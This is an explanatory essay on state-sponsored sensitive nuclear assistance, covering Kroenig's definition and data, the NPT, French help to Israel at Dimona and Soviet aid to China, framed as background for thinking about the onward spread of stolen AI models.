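# State-Sponsored Nuclear Assistance, Proliferation Networks and the Onward Spread of Stolen AI Models

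## What counts as sensitive nuclear assistance

Nuclear assistance is help that one country gives another with nuclear technology. Most of it is for civil uses such as electricity, medicine and research. A small part gives the recipient the means to make a bomb, and political scientists call that part sensitive nuclear assistance. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) counts nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and finds that China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Pakistan then became a source itself, and from 1987 to 2002 Iran, Libya and North Korea obtained nuclear technology through a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan.

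The harm from the theft of an advanced AI model depends partly on whether the thief keeps it or passes it on. States and traders have faced the same choice with nuclear technology for decades. Using their record as evidence requires a careful definition of assistance, because a loose one would include almost every nuclear program, while a strict one would leave only a handful of cases.

### Fissile material, enrichment and reprocessing

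A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither exists in nature in usable amounts, so a country has to make, buy or steal the material. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making it as the hardest step in building a weapon.

Uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, makes up a small fraction of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that fraction. The isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by a slight difference in weight. Most plants now do this with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed. The same centrifuges can produce both the lightly enriched uranium that power stations need and the highly enriched uranium that bombs need. Wood and colleagues point out that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could also make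 the uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

States obtain plutonium by reprocessing used reactor fuel. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs, and a reprocessing plant chemically separates that plutonium from the rest of the fuel. Without such a plant, the plutonium stays mixed with highly radioactive waste. Reprocessing also has a civil use, because some reactors can use the recovered plutonium as fuel.

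Designing a nuclear weapon has been easier than producing the material to go in it, which is where most national programs have spent their time and money. In the 1960s the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how hard the design was in a secret exercise called the Nth Country Experiment. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them for a credible design based only on unclassified information. They produced one, though they did not have to make the material.

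### Kroenig's definition and his twelve recipients

Kroenig's definition follows from this order of difficulty. A state receives sensitive nuclear assistance if a capable supplier state helps it design and build nuclear weapons, gives it a significant quantity of weapons-grade fissile material, or helps it build enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material. Supplying key components for a plant is enough. For a significant quantity, Kroenig refers to the threshold set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs. That threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

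The definition excludes research and power reactors, scientific exchanges and the training that comes with them, uranium surveying and mining, fuel services, and the missiles and aircraft that could carry a bomb. Excluding reactors leaves out some worrying cases. Iraq counts as a recipient because Italy helped it with reprocessing, but the French-supplied reactor at Osiraq, which worried Israel enough to bomb it in 1981, does not count. The reactor that North Korea may have helped Syria build between 2001 and 2007 does not count either. Kroenig concedes that the line between sensitive and ordinary help is often fuzzy in practice. He defends where he draws it by arguing that experts broadly agree that enrichment and reprocessing plants pose a direct risk and that other civil technology poses much less.

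With that rule, and a requirement that at least two sources confirm each case, Kroenig arrives at twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000.

| Recipient | First assistance | Supplier | Type of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design |
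| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing |
| Brazil | 1979 | West Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing |
| Iran | 1984–1995 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment |

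Six suppliers account for all the sensitive nuclear assistance that Kroenig counts, and France, with five customers, is the most frequent. China and Pakistan each received help and later gave it, a pattern called onward transfer. Many analysts suspect that Pakistan also gave Iran and North Korea a weapon design, but Kroenig found no firm evidence of this and left it out.

The list does not fully match Kroenig's own text. It includes French reprocessing help to Egypt in 1980, yet the text presents Egypt as a country that suppliers repeatedly turned away. No row mentions fissile material, although the text reports that China gave Pakistan significant quantities of highly enriched uranium in the 1980s. Kroenig also assumes that the list misses few secret transfers because they usually come to light within a few years. But Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and components in 1987,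 and Wood and colleagues recount that outsiders revealed the program only in 2002. Any such list could still omit a transfer that the buyer hid well or never used.

### Cases at the edge

Britain is the most awkward omission. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, notes that a British group worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, until the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from its American sources. British scientists came home having helped to build a bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952. The case is probably not counted as a transfer from a nuclear supplier to a non-nuclear recipient because the wartime Manhattan Project was joint work by governments that did not yet have a weapon.

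The Soviet Union also began with American work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group, passed Soviet intelligence documents on the plutonium bomb. The definition excludes this espionage because no supplier state agreed to it. It also excludes reactors, such as the research reactor that Canada supplied to India for peaceful use, in which India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

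Each of these decisions is defensible, but together they can double the total. Kroenig counts three assisted countries out of nine. Adding Britain makes four, also counting espionage makes five, and counting the Canadian reactor makes six. A claim that most nuclear powers had foreign help, or that most did not, therefore means little without a definition of help.

American help to France raises a different difficulty, because France already had the bomb, which it first tested in 1960. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that the United States had secretly been helping France improve its missiles and warheads. For the warheads, the Americans gave "negative guidance": French scientists described what they were doing, and American officials indicated whether they were on the right track. Ullman dated the program to 1973. The White House confirmed that it had shared some weapons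 information since 1972 but denied that this broke US law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Declassified papers have since dated the start to 1970–71, according to the History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance for French Nuclear Forces* (2011).

Kroenig's definition excludes American help to France because it covers only recipients without nuclear weapons, and the missile help would fall outside it in any case. An Atlantic Council essay defends a similar view on political grounds. It argues that France was already legally a nuclear power, so Washington was not secretly contradicting its stated policy, though it may have violated the spirit, and at times the letter, of its own atomic energy legislation. Leaving France off the list of twelve is reasonable for counting the new nuclear states that foreign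 help has created, but it omits good evidence of how readily governments share weapons secrets with their friends.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

A supplier can hand over a blueprint faster than the skill to use it. A chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), written with Graham Spinardi, distinguishes explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, then store, copy and send to others without meeting them. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has fully written down, and that perhaps nobody could. The chapter's everyday example is riding a bicycle, which people learn by trying and falling off, not from a manual.

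MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from Los Alamos. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that once the plutonium was available the rest would be easy. The first plans for the laboratory provided for a few dozen people, but less than three years later its technical staff numbered around 3,000. Much of the work went into practical matters that had looked trivial on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, and concluded that the Soviet and British programs both set out to reproduce an American design but ended up reinventing much of it.

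Dennis adds a case from the United States. When the government opened Livermore as a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests still failed. The comparison is imperfect because Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials. Dennis concludes from the wider record that a program without tacit knowledge will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but that the lack of it will probably not stop a determined state.

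A country can also get around the gap by acquiring relevant skills from civil nuclear power or ordinary arms manufacturing, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Better equipment can also reduce the need for skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. It once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but now anyone with basic training can do it with a machine.

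Kroenig's data record only whether a country has ever received sensitive help, so they do not distinguish a supplier that sends documents from one that sends people. Pakistan and Libya both count as recipients. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had helped with was fully working. Khan promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it.

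### Gifts, sales and private trade

The definition also sets no condition on price. Suppliers have often provided sensitive technology for little or nothing because they wanted the recipient to have it, as Kroenig found in earlier research. Between 1958 and 1960, the Soviet Union "loaned" China the main components for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, partly because Soviet leaders feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. Khan, by contrast, offered old Pakistani centrifuge parts and blueprints for sale on the black market. Iran and Libya bought from him, but Iraq declined because it feared a sting operation.

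Whether a supplier was paid matters because it is evidence of motive. A supplier that gives away something expensive presumably expects a strategic benefit and will have few possible recipients, while one that sells for profit has reason to look for more buyers. The evidence is imperfect, since governments can pay each other in ways that leave no invoice, and a state may charge full commercial price for a sale it makes for political reasons.

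It is harder still to decide whether a state was the supplier. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk by Kroenig, describes sensitive assistance as "state-sponsored transfers", which would exclude purely private trade. Germany, for example, is not listed as a supplier to Iraq, because the several disaffected German engineers who helped Iraq build and test a centrifuge before the 1991 Gulf War were acting for themselves. Kroenig counts Khan's deals as state-sponsored because, he argues, Pakistani heads of state and army chiefs actively supported them. If Khan was mainly a private trader, Libya and North Korea had no state supplier, and the number of recipients would fall from twelve to ten. Iran would stay on the list because China also supplied it.

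### What the NPT forbids and allows

The law on transfers rests mainly on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970. The treaty divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

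UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out what each class has promised:

- Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and may not seek or receive help in making them.
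- Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all members to peaceful nuclear energy, in conformity with Articles I and II, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it.

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers members that export fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes. The exporter must make sure that the material comes under IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting meant to detect diversion to weapons.

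These rules do not match Kroenig's definition. Helping a state design a bomb is sensitive assistance, but Article I forbids it only when the supplier is a nuclear-weapon state and the recipient is not. The ban does not cover American advice to France on its warheads, because France is a nuclear-weapon state. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are also sensitive under Kroenig's definition, yet the treaty allows members to sell them for peaceful use under safeguards. According to *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023), even enriching uranium to weapons grade would not in itself violate safeguards, although other governments would almost certainly take it as a prelude to a weapon.

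Timing weakened the treaty further. The Soviet Union had begun helping China, and France had begun helping Israel, about a decade before it existed. France and China joined only in 1992, and Pakistan never has. Of the six suppliers in the table, only Italy and West Germany were members when their listed help began, and Article I did not apply to them because they were non-nuclear-weapon states.

Governments have since added rules that come closer to the line Kroenig draws. Highsmith explains that US law cuts off economic and military aid to countries that transfer or receive enrichment or reprocessing technology, unless the president grants a waiver. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed by exporting states in the 1970s, agreed to limit sales of the same technology. The NPT does not directly address private traders, but UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to criminalize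 their dealings and keep strict export controls. Wood and colleagues warn that poorer governments struggle to enforce the resolution.

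## France and Israel: helping an enemy's enemy

According to Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), France gave Israel sensitive nuclear assistance from 1959 to 1965, and Israel had probably built its first nuclear weapon by 1967. Israel has never publicly acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so historians have had to reconstruct the program's history from foreign archives and interviews. Avner Cohen, an Israeli-American historian, did much of this work. His 1998 book *Israel and the Bomb* is the definitive history, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Avner Cohen's Interview*.

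Documents that are now public show which French leaders approved the help and some of what they hoped to gain. Kroenig uses the case to support a general theory of why states help others get the bomb, and the theory fits this case better than any other known one.

### From Algeria and Suez to the Dimona agreement

David Ben-Gurion returned as Israel's prime minister in 1955 and soon ordered a secret study of whether the country could build what it would need to make nuclear explosives. Cohen and Burr (2015) write in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, a collection of declassified American documents, that Ben-Gurion gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defense ministry. Ernst David Bergmann, the chemist who chaired Israel's atomic energy commission, wanted the country to rely on itself, but Peres thought it should buy the most complete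 package available from a foreign supplier. From 1955 to 1957, Israel's small circle of scientists and officials argued heatedly over whether a weapon was feasible or even desirable, according to the National Security Archive's *About 'Israel and the Bomb'*.

Israel first turned to the United States. In July 1956 Bergmann asked for help with a 10-megawatt reactor and for 10 tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The US Atomic Energy Commission replied in September that it would agree only if Israel accepted stricter inspections, because such a reactor could produce plutonium. Israel dropped the request.

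France had more reason to agree. Its army was fighting Algerian nationalists supported by Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of Egypt, who also led the Arab states opposed to Israel. In July 1956 Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal, and France, Britain and Israel began to plan an attack on Egypt.

The nuclear deal and the war plan advanced at the same time. In September the French and Israeli atomic commissions agreed in principle on the sale of a small research reactor. On 22–24 October French, British and Israeli leaders met secretly at Sèvres, outside Paris, to settle plans for the invasion of Egypt. The reactor sale received political approval at the end of the meeting, as a side issue. At this stage the sale was limited and did not include a reprocessing plant.

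The invasion began days later and soon collapsed under American and Soviet pressure. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, threatened rocket attacks on London, Paris and Tel Aviv, probably as a bluff. Cohen and Burr argue that the experience strengthened France's earlier decision to build its own bomb, and that France then agreed to help Israel do the same. André Finkelstein, who worked on international affairs at the French atomic energy commission, accepted in the *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993) that Suez had been a strong incentive for France's own program, but he saw no strong connection between the French and Israeli decisions. He thought French support for Israel was older than the Suez campaign.

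Peres spent the next year asking for more, and the small research reactor became a large one for producing plutonium. It was about the same class as the G-1 reactor at Marcoule, where France made plutonium for its own weapons. Peres signed the final package in Paris in October 1957; Cohen and Burr give both the 3rd and the 30th as the date. By Cohen's account, Peres obtained it on the last day of Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury's government. Finkelstein attributed the long delay mostly to a French administration that could not make decisions.

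### The reactor, the reprocessing plant and the people

Construction began in about 1958 near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Israel later told the United States that the reactor would have a capacity of 24 megawatts, but the Israelis had asked for a design that they could run at higher power, and Finkelstein confirmed that the French understood what they wanted. In August 1957, before Peres had signed, the Norwegian nuclear official Gunnar Randers had already described the project in a letter as a 40-megawatt "production reactor".

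The French help counts as sensitive assistance because it also included a reprocessing plant, deep underground. Cohen treats this costly and extremely secret plant as the best evidence that Israel intended from the start to be able to build weapons, in a passage from *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010) reproduced in the blog post *Cohen on the purpose of Dimona*. The French company Saint-Gobain, which had built the plutonium plant at Marcoule, held contracts for the Israeli plant. Finkelstein had never seen the contracts but did not believe that anyone could have built it without the French government's approval. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, French officials first publicly acknowledged their country's part in the plant in 1986, after Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, revealed details of the site.

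France sent people as well as equipment. Under a 1954 exchange agreement, Israel received unpublished French reports and sent students to French nuclear centers. In December 1960, CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that French aid to Dimona included equipment, personnel, training and fuel. As many as 2,500 French people may have been living secretly in Dimona by the end of the 1950s, according to the Nuclear Museum. They could not write home directly, so they sent their letters through a false post-office box in Latin America. Years of working side by side could pass on tacit knowledge and may have been worth as much as the hardware.

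The evidence for help with weapon design is weaker, although Kroenig's list of recipients includes such help. In November 1960 the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, told the British ambassador of unconfirmed reports that France might be giving Israel the "know how" to build "crude atomic bombs". Cohen has also discussed strong rumors that senior Israeli scientists watched France's first nuclear test, in the Sahara in February 1960. Finkelstein did not believe the rumors, and nobody has produced proof.

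Israel also needed heavy water, and Norway sold it 20 tons under an agreement of 25 February 1959. The Norwegian company Noratom bought back surplus heavy water it had sold to Britain, and the British shipped it straight to Israel. Randers was willing to be flexible about controls, but the Norwegian foreign ministry insisted on a promise of peaceful use and a right to inspect. The Norwegians kept the sale quiet because they feared for their diplomatic standing and their business in the Middle East.

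Guy Mollet, the prime minister who approved the first deal, had agreed to sell Israel a reactor but at a very high price, Finkelstein recalled, and Israel had to buy two dilapidated French ships as part of the payment. Finkelstein did not know the total, and American officials estimated it without seeing the contract. Herter put the cost of the reactor at $40–80 million, and Eisenhower mentioned evidence that the project cost $100–200 million. When Herter asked how Israel had paid, the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, said he assumed the money came from the United States.

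### De Gaulle's order to stop

Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, inherited an agreement that two earlier governments had made, and ordered the project to stop. In Finkelstein's view, he wanted peace in Algeria and needed a gesture toward the Arab governments, but was not especially hostile to Israel.

Finkelstein told Cohen that, according to the head of the French company in charge of the work, the French government then instructed the company to dismiss everyone on the project. The company did so, and the same day the Israelis set up another company and hired the same people to finish the job. This account is second-hand, and Finkelstein did not say when the events happened.

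According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, France decided in 1960 to suspend the project, then agreed in November, after months of negotiation, that the reactor could go ahead in return for Israeli promises. As Cohen understands it, Couve and Peres agreed to end help between the two governments, including French supervision of the reprocessing plant, while Saint-Gobain finished some of its contracts. Finkelstein thought this was probably right, and that de Gaulle probably knew the work was continuing but needed an official position that it had stopped.

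Couve offered the Americans reassurance in December 1960, telling Herter that France would supply the reactor's raw materials and take back any plutonium it produced. Under that arrangement, Israel would have had no material for a bomb and little use for its own reprocessing plant, yet French companies were helping to build one.

### American objections

The United States had opposed the spread of nuclear weapons since 1946, and Israel hid Dimona from Washington above all. In the summer of 1960 an employee of an American company that had installed a small research reactor in Israel told US diplomats that the French were building a much larger one near Beersheba. That September the US ambassador flew over the area in a helicopter. When someone on board asked about the building site, Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official, improvised and said it was a textile plant.

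American officials asked the French as well. A member of the French atomic energy commission told them flatly that the commission was not helping Israel to build a nuclear power reactor. This was literally true, because Dimona was not meant to generate power. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* treats the statement as a deliberate attempt to mislead. Cohen and Burr are more cautious, because the project was so secret inside the commission that the official may not have known about it.

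On 8 December 1960, US intelligence agencies concluded that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of Dimona. They expected Israel to produce some weapons-grade plutonium in 1963–64, and possibly as early as 1962. They were less sure about reprocessing. At a meeting with Eisenhower on 19 December, the president's science adviser doubted that the site had a separation plant, while the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission insisted that it did. US intelligence agencies remained unsure for at least another decade.

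Eisenhower and his advisers were privately angry but careful in public. They pressed Israel to admit IAEA inspectors and considered withholding economic aid, but apparently did not withhold it. Eisenhower had only weeks left in office. John F. Kennedy put much more pressure on Israel. His officials worried about being drawn into a war, and the Wilson Center mentions a 1963 intelligence estimate that warned that a regional clash could accidentally escalate into one between the superpowers. Lyndon Johnson concluded that the United States had limited leverage. Richard Nixon accepted Israel's nuclear status in an understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir, on condition that it stayed secret.

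Cohen and Burr argue that if the Americans had found the project one or two years earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended it. Nobody can test that claim, but it bears on how far France was free to ignore American wishes.

### Kroenig's theory of supply

Scholars have long disagreed about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world safer or more dangerous. *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (Kroenig, 2009) argues that both sides look at the total effect and overlook how it differs between countries. A new nuclear state is a bigger problem for some countries than for others, and may even help a few.

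Kroenig attributes the difference to power projection. He defines a state as powerful relative to another if it could invade the other with ground troops, and weak otherwise. The same country can therefore be powerful relative to a neighbor and weak relative to a distant state. The United States is powerful relative to almost every other state.

In the 2010 account Kroenig lists five costs that a new nuclear state imposes on states able to invade it:

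1. They can no longer intervene so freely, because the new nuclear state might use its weapons against them.
2. Their threats lose value. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and few governments would believe a threat to invade a nuclear-armed country.
3. Regional crises may drag them in, because they are the ones with the means to send troops.
4. They have to spend diplomatic, military and intelligence resources on stopping new nuclear programs and watching the ones that succeed.
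5. Their alliances weaken. A country with its own bomb has less need of a protector, so an offer of protection buys less influence.

A state that could never have invaded the new nuclear power avoids nearly all of these disadvantages. It does not lose the ability to intervene or make credible threats, because it never had either. It also cannot send troops into the region's crises and has no protection to offer. If the new bomb constrains a stronger rival, the weak state benefits.

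According to George Michael's review of *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig argues that the ability to project power is too valuable for a powerful state to give up, even in exchange for bringing its troops home and having allies that can defend themselves. If its allies no longer needed its protection, the state would save money but lose much of its influence over them.

Kroenig derives three conditions for supply from these disadvantages. The first is that the supplier is weak relative to the recipient. A government that could invade the recipient would lose some freedom of action by helping it build a bomb. Governments without that power have much less to lose, so supply should be more likely the less power the supplier has over the recipient.

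A supplier needs a reason to hand over something so valuable, even when the transfer would do it little harm. The second condition, a common enemy, provides one. If the recipient's bomb would restrain a state that also threatens the supplier, the supplier weakens its enemy without fighting it. France could expect a nuclear-armed Israel to limit what Nasser could do in the region.

The third condition is independence from a superpower. A superpower can send forces almost anywhere, so a new nuclear state harms its interests wherever that state is. It therefore has reason to refuse such help itself and to stop others from giving it. Its pressure works best on countries that rely on it for their security, because they would lose more without its protection than they could gain from the transfer. Michael gives the example of Argentina, a member of a US-led defense treaty, which considered supplying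 Libya with reprocessing facilities in 1985 and withdrew after American pressure.

Kroenig presents the conditions as tendencies, so a single exception would not refute them. They also allow for a country's behavior to change as its position does. Kroenig expected China to become more careful about nuclear exports as its armed forces gained reach. He also warned that states that lost a superpower protector when the Soviet Union collapsed, such as North Korea, might become more willing to sell.

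### The 2009 statistical test

Kroenig (2009) tested the theory on data for 1951–2000 in *Exporting the Bomb*, an article that preceded the book. IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance* lists the possible suppliers as the nuclear-armed states and others that had mastered part of the process of making fissile material, and the possible recipients as all states without nuclear weapons. IGERT is the American research training program that supported Kroenig's doctoral work.

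A test of this kind compares the pairs of countries in which a transfer took place with the far larger number in which none did. Transfers are so rare that ordinary methods can mislead. Ten capable suppliers and a hundred possible recipients would have 50,000 opportunities over fifty years, counting one per pair per year, while Kroenig's list of recipients contains only fourteen supplier–recipient pairs. The article cites a form of logistic regression that corrects for the tendency to underestimate the probability of rare events. It also cites work on matching, which compares cases that are alike in most respects but differ in the factor of interest.

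The results supported all three conditions. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) summarizes them and adds that NPT members were less likely to provide nuclear assistance. The direction of these relationships is more trustworthy than their estimated size, because there were so few transfers that recoding one or two could change the numbers considerably. France accounts for five of the fourteen pairs, so it also heavily influences what looks like a worldwide pattern.

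Kroenig found no support for explanations that put economic motives first. IGERT describes the finding a little more softly, saying that economic factors and trade dependence had a small influence and that states sometimes supplied nuclear assistance for gain, but not when doing so undermined their own security. On that reading, money can still decide whether a sale happens when the strategic risk is low.

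National economic statistics are also a poor measure of who profits. Wellerstein (2012), in a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, points out that a sum too small to matter to a state may be very tempting to an individual. The same applies to an agency or company. The price Mollet demanded for Dimona would barely show up in French output or trade figures, but it could matter a great deal to the atomic energy commission.

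Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* offers some independent support for the second condition. Using more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements, Fuhrmann found that states tend to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies tend to help other democracies. France and Israel were both democracies, so their cooperation fits more than one of these patterns.

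### What the French case cannot show

Kroenig carried out case studies while developing the theory, and the resulting book devotes a chapter to France and Israel. A case that helped shape a theory, or was chosen to illustrate it, is not an independent test of it. The historian Wellerstein thinks the theory works exceptionally well for France and Israel and that the archival evidence supports it, but finds the argument less certain where the records are closed.

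Even here, the three conditions do not fit equally well. The common enemy is easy to document. French leaders were fighting in Algeria, blamed Nasser for helping the rebels, and joined Israel in planning a war against Egypt in the same weeks that they approved the first reactor sale.

French weakness relative to Israel is less obvious. In November 1956 French troops landed in Egypt, which borders Israel, and this suggests that France could have reached Israel too. But France had acted with Britain and had to withdraw under pressure, and no French government wanted to invade Israel. If France helped Israel because it had no wish to invade, friendship explains the help as much as military reach does.

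It is even harder to show that France was independent of the United States in 1957. Michael argues that France was indifferent to American pressure because it had nuclear weapons, but France did not test one until 1960. When Peres signed the agreement, France was a NATO member without a bomb, and it had given way to American pressure less than a year before. Its leaders kept the project secret from Washington, which they would not have needed to do if they had felt free to ignore American objections. A state that depends on a protector may still be able to provide nuclear assistance in secret, as long as the protector does not find out.

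The theory also treats France as a single actor, but Finkelstein described people who wanted different things. Francis Perrin, a senior scientist at the atomic energy commission, strongly favored Israel. Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the commission, supported the sale "just to make money". The army's representative on the commission's board hoped Israel would pass on American secrets because half of American physicists were supposedly Jewish, an argument Finkelstein called stupid. The foreign ministry opposed the project, and Couve was not fully informed.

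Finkelstein is an imperfect witness because he was speaking more than thirty years later, had been only "partly informed" at the time and often answered leading questions. Still, his account makes it difficult to single out one French motive. He thought that Mollet and Bourgès-Maunoury probably wanted to help Israel survive, and that there was also strong feeling in France against the Arab world. Either motive would have led to the same decision, as would Guillaumat's interest in the money.

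De Gaulle's change of course comes closest to testing Kroenig's second condition within this case. As he sought peace in Algeria, a common front against Egypt became less valuable, and he tried to end the cooperation, much as the condition implies. But French assistance continued until 1965, three years after Algeria became independent. By then, companies had contracts they wanted to complete, and the Israelis could hire French staff directly.

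## The Soviet Union, China and Pakistan: a recipient becomes a supplier

The Soviet Union began helping China with nuclear technology in 1955 and recalled its last nuclear experts in 1960, a much sharper break than the one between France and Israel. China tested a bomb in 1964 anyway, and by the early 1980s it was helping Pakistan build one. Kroenig suggests that much of the history of proliferation is a chain of such transfers.

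Historians know far more about Soviet nuclear aid to China than about Chinese aid to Pakistan. Chinese and Russian archives have released many papers on Soviet aid, and some of the people involved have given interviews. The evidence on Pakistan comes mostly from censored American documents and from A. Q. Khan, who had his own reasons for telling the story.

### Soviet aid to China, 1955–1958

Mao Zedong, China's leader, had publicly dismissed the atomic bomb as a "paper tiger" but wanted one. In October 1954 he asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help. Khrushchev was surprised and replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that it should spend its money on its economy. He offered only a small research reactor. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces how this offer grew into six agreements.

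| Date | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| January 1955 | Uranium | Soviet geologists and equipment for a joint search; China could sell its surplus to the Soviet Union |
| April 1955 | Nuclear physics | A research reactor, a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), fuel and training |
| August 1956 | Uranium, revised | China took over the mines, but Soviet experts stayed |
| August 1956 | Nuclear industry | Help in building nuclear plants and laboratories |
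| October 1957 | Weapons | A sample atomic bomb with blueprints, enrichment equipment, missiles and help with a test site |
| September 1958 | Nuclear industry, expanded | Detailed terms for each project, with completion due in 1959 or 1960 |

Soviet nuclear aid before October 1957 was officially for civil purposes. But China's leaders had approved a secret weapons program on 15 January 1955, two days before the Soviet government announced its offer of aid. Chinese officials repeatedly told their Soviet counterparts that they mainly wanted to learn how to make material for a bomb, but the Soviet officials did not respond.

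In the agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union explicitly offered China help with nuclear weapons, promising a "teaching model" of an atomic bomb. It also agreed to sell China equipment for an enrichment plant and to supply uranium hexafluoride, the compound such a plant processes, to start it up. A senior Soviet negotiator told the Chinese that his country had never offered such an agreement before. The Soviet Union then loaned China components for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, according to Kroenig, who relies on *China Builds the Bomb*, a 1988 history by John Lewis and Xue Litai.

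People were at least as important as components. A former Chinese vice minister recalled more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the ministry that ran the nuclear program, while Russian sources put the number at 640. One of them, Evgeny Vorobyev, arrived at China's main physics institute in May 1957, when it had about 60 nuclear physicists. When he left in November 1959, it had 6,000, according to the institute's former head. The later figure probably includes technicians and other staff, but the institute had still grown enormously. Chinese physicists also worked at the socialist countries' joint institute in Dubna, near Moscow, and China paid a fifth of that institute's costs.

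Soviet weapons scientists went to China in 1958 and lectured on how an atomic bomb works. Kroenig's list of recipients mentions Soviet help only with reprocessing and enrichment, but these lectures look like help with weapon design too. Moscow limited the lectures to a design from 1951 and rejected a proposal to share a more advanced one. Each specialist could discuss only the part of the bomb he was responsible for.

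Other experts were unsure what they were allowed to say. A 1957 report to the Soviet leadership described teachers in China so afraid of revealing secrets that they repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. When a missile general asked Moscow how far his lectures could go, his commander told him not to answer Chinese questions at all. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's weapons research, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted China to copy outdated equipment and stay well behind.

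### The refusal of 1959 and the withdrawal of 1960

On 23 August 1958, without consulting Moscow, China began shelling Jinmen, an island off its coast held by the rival Nationalist government on Taiwan. The Soviet Union publicly promised to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons, and so shared responsibility for a crisis it had not expected.

A quarrel over a missile made matters worse. An American-made Sidewinder fired by a Taiwanese aircraft had landed in China without exploding, and the Soviet Union asked to examine it. The Chinese delayed for months, then handed it over badly reassembled and missing a crucial sensor. The Soviet side never learned whether the Chinese had lost the sensor or kept it.

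Khrushchev now regretted the 1957 agreement, and Soviet officials found reasons not to deliver the sample bomb. They asked China to build a storeroom for it, then complained that the storeroom was not secure enough. The Chinese improved the storeroom and Soviet security specialists approved it, but the bomb still did not come. According to a Russian oral history, the bomb and its documents had been sitting under guard in sealed railcars for about half a year.

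The refusal came in a letter that the Soviet Communist Party approved on 20 June 1959. Soviet leaders explained that Western governments might abandon talks on banning nuclear tests if they learned that the Soviet Union was giving China a sample weapon. The Soviet leaders suggested waiting two years, and argued that China would lose nothing because it needed at least that long to produce fissile material. China later code-named its first bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter.

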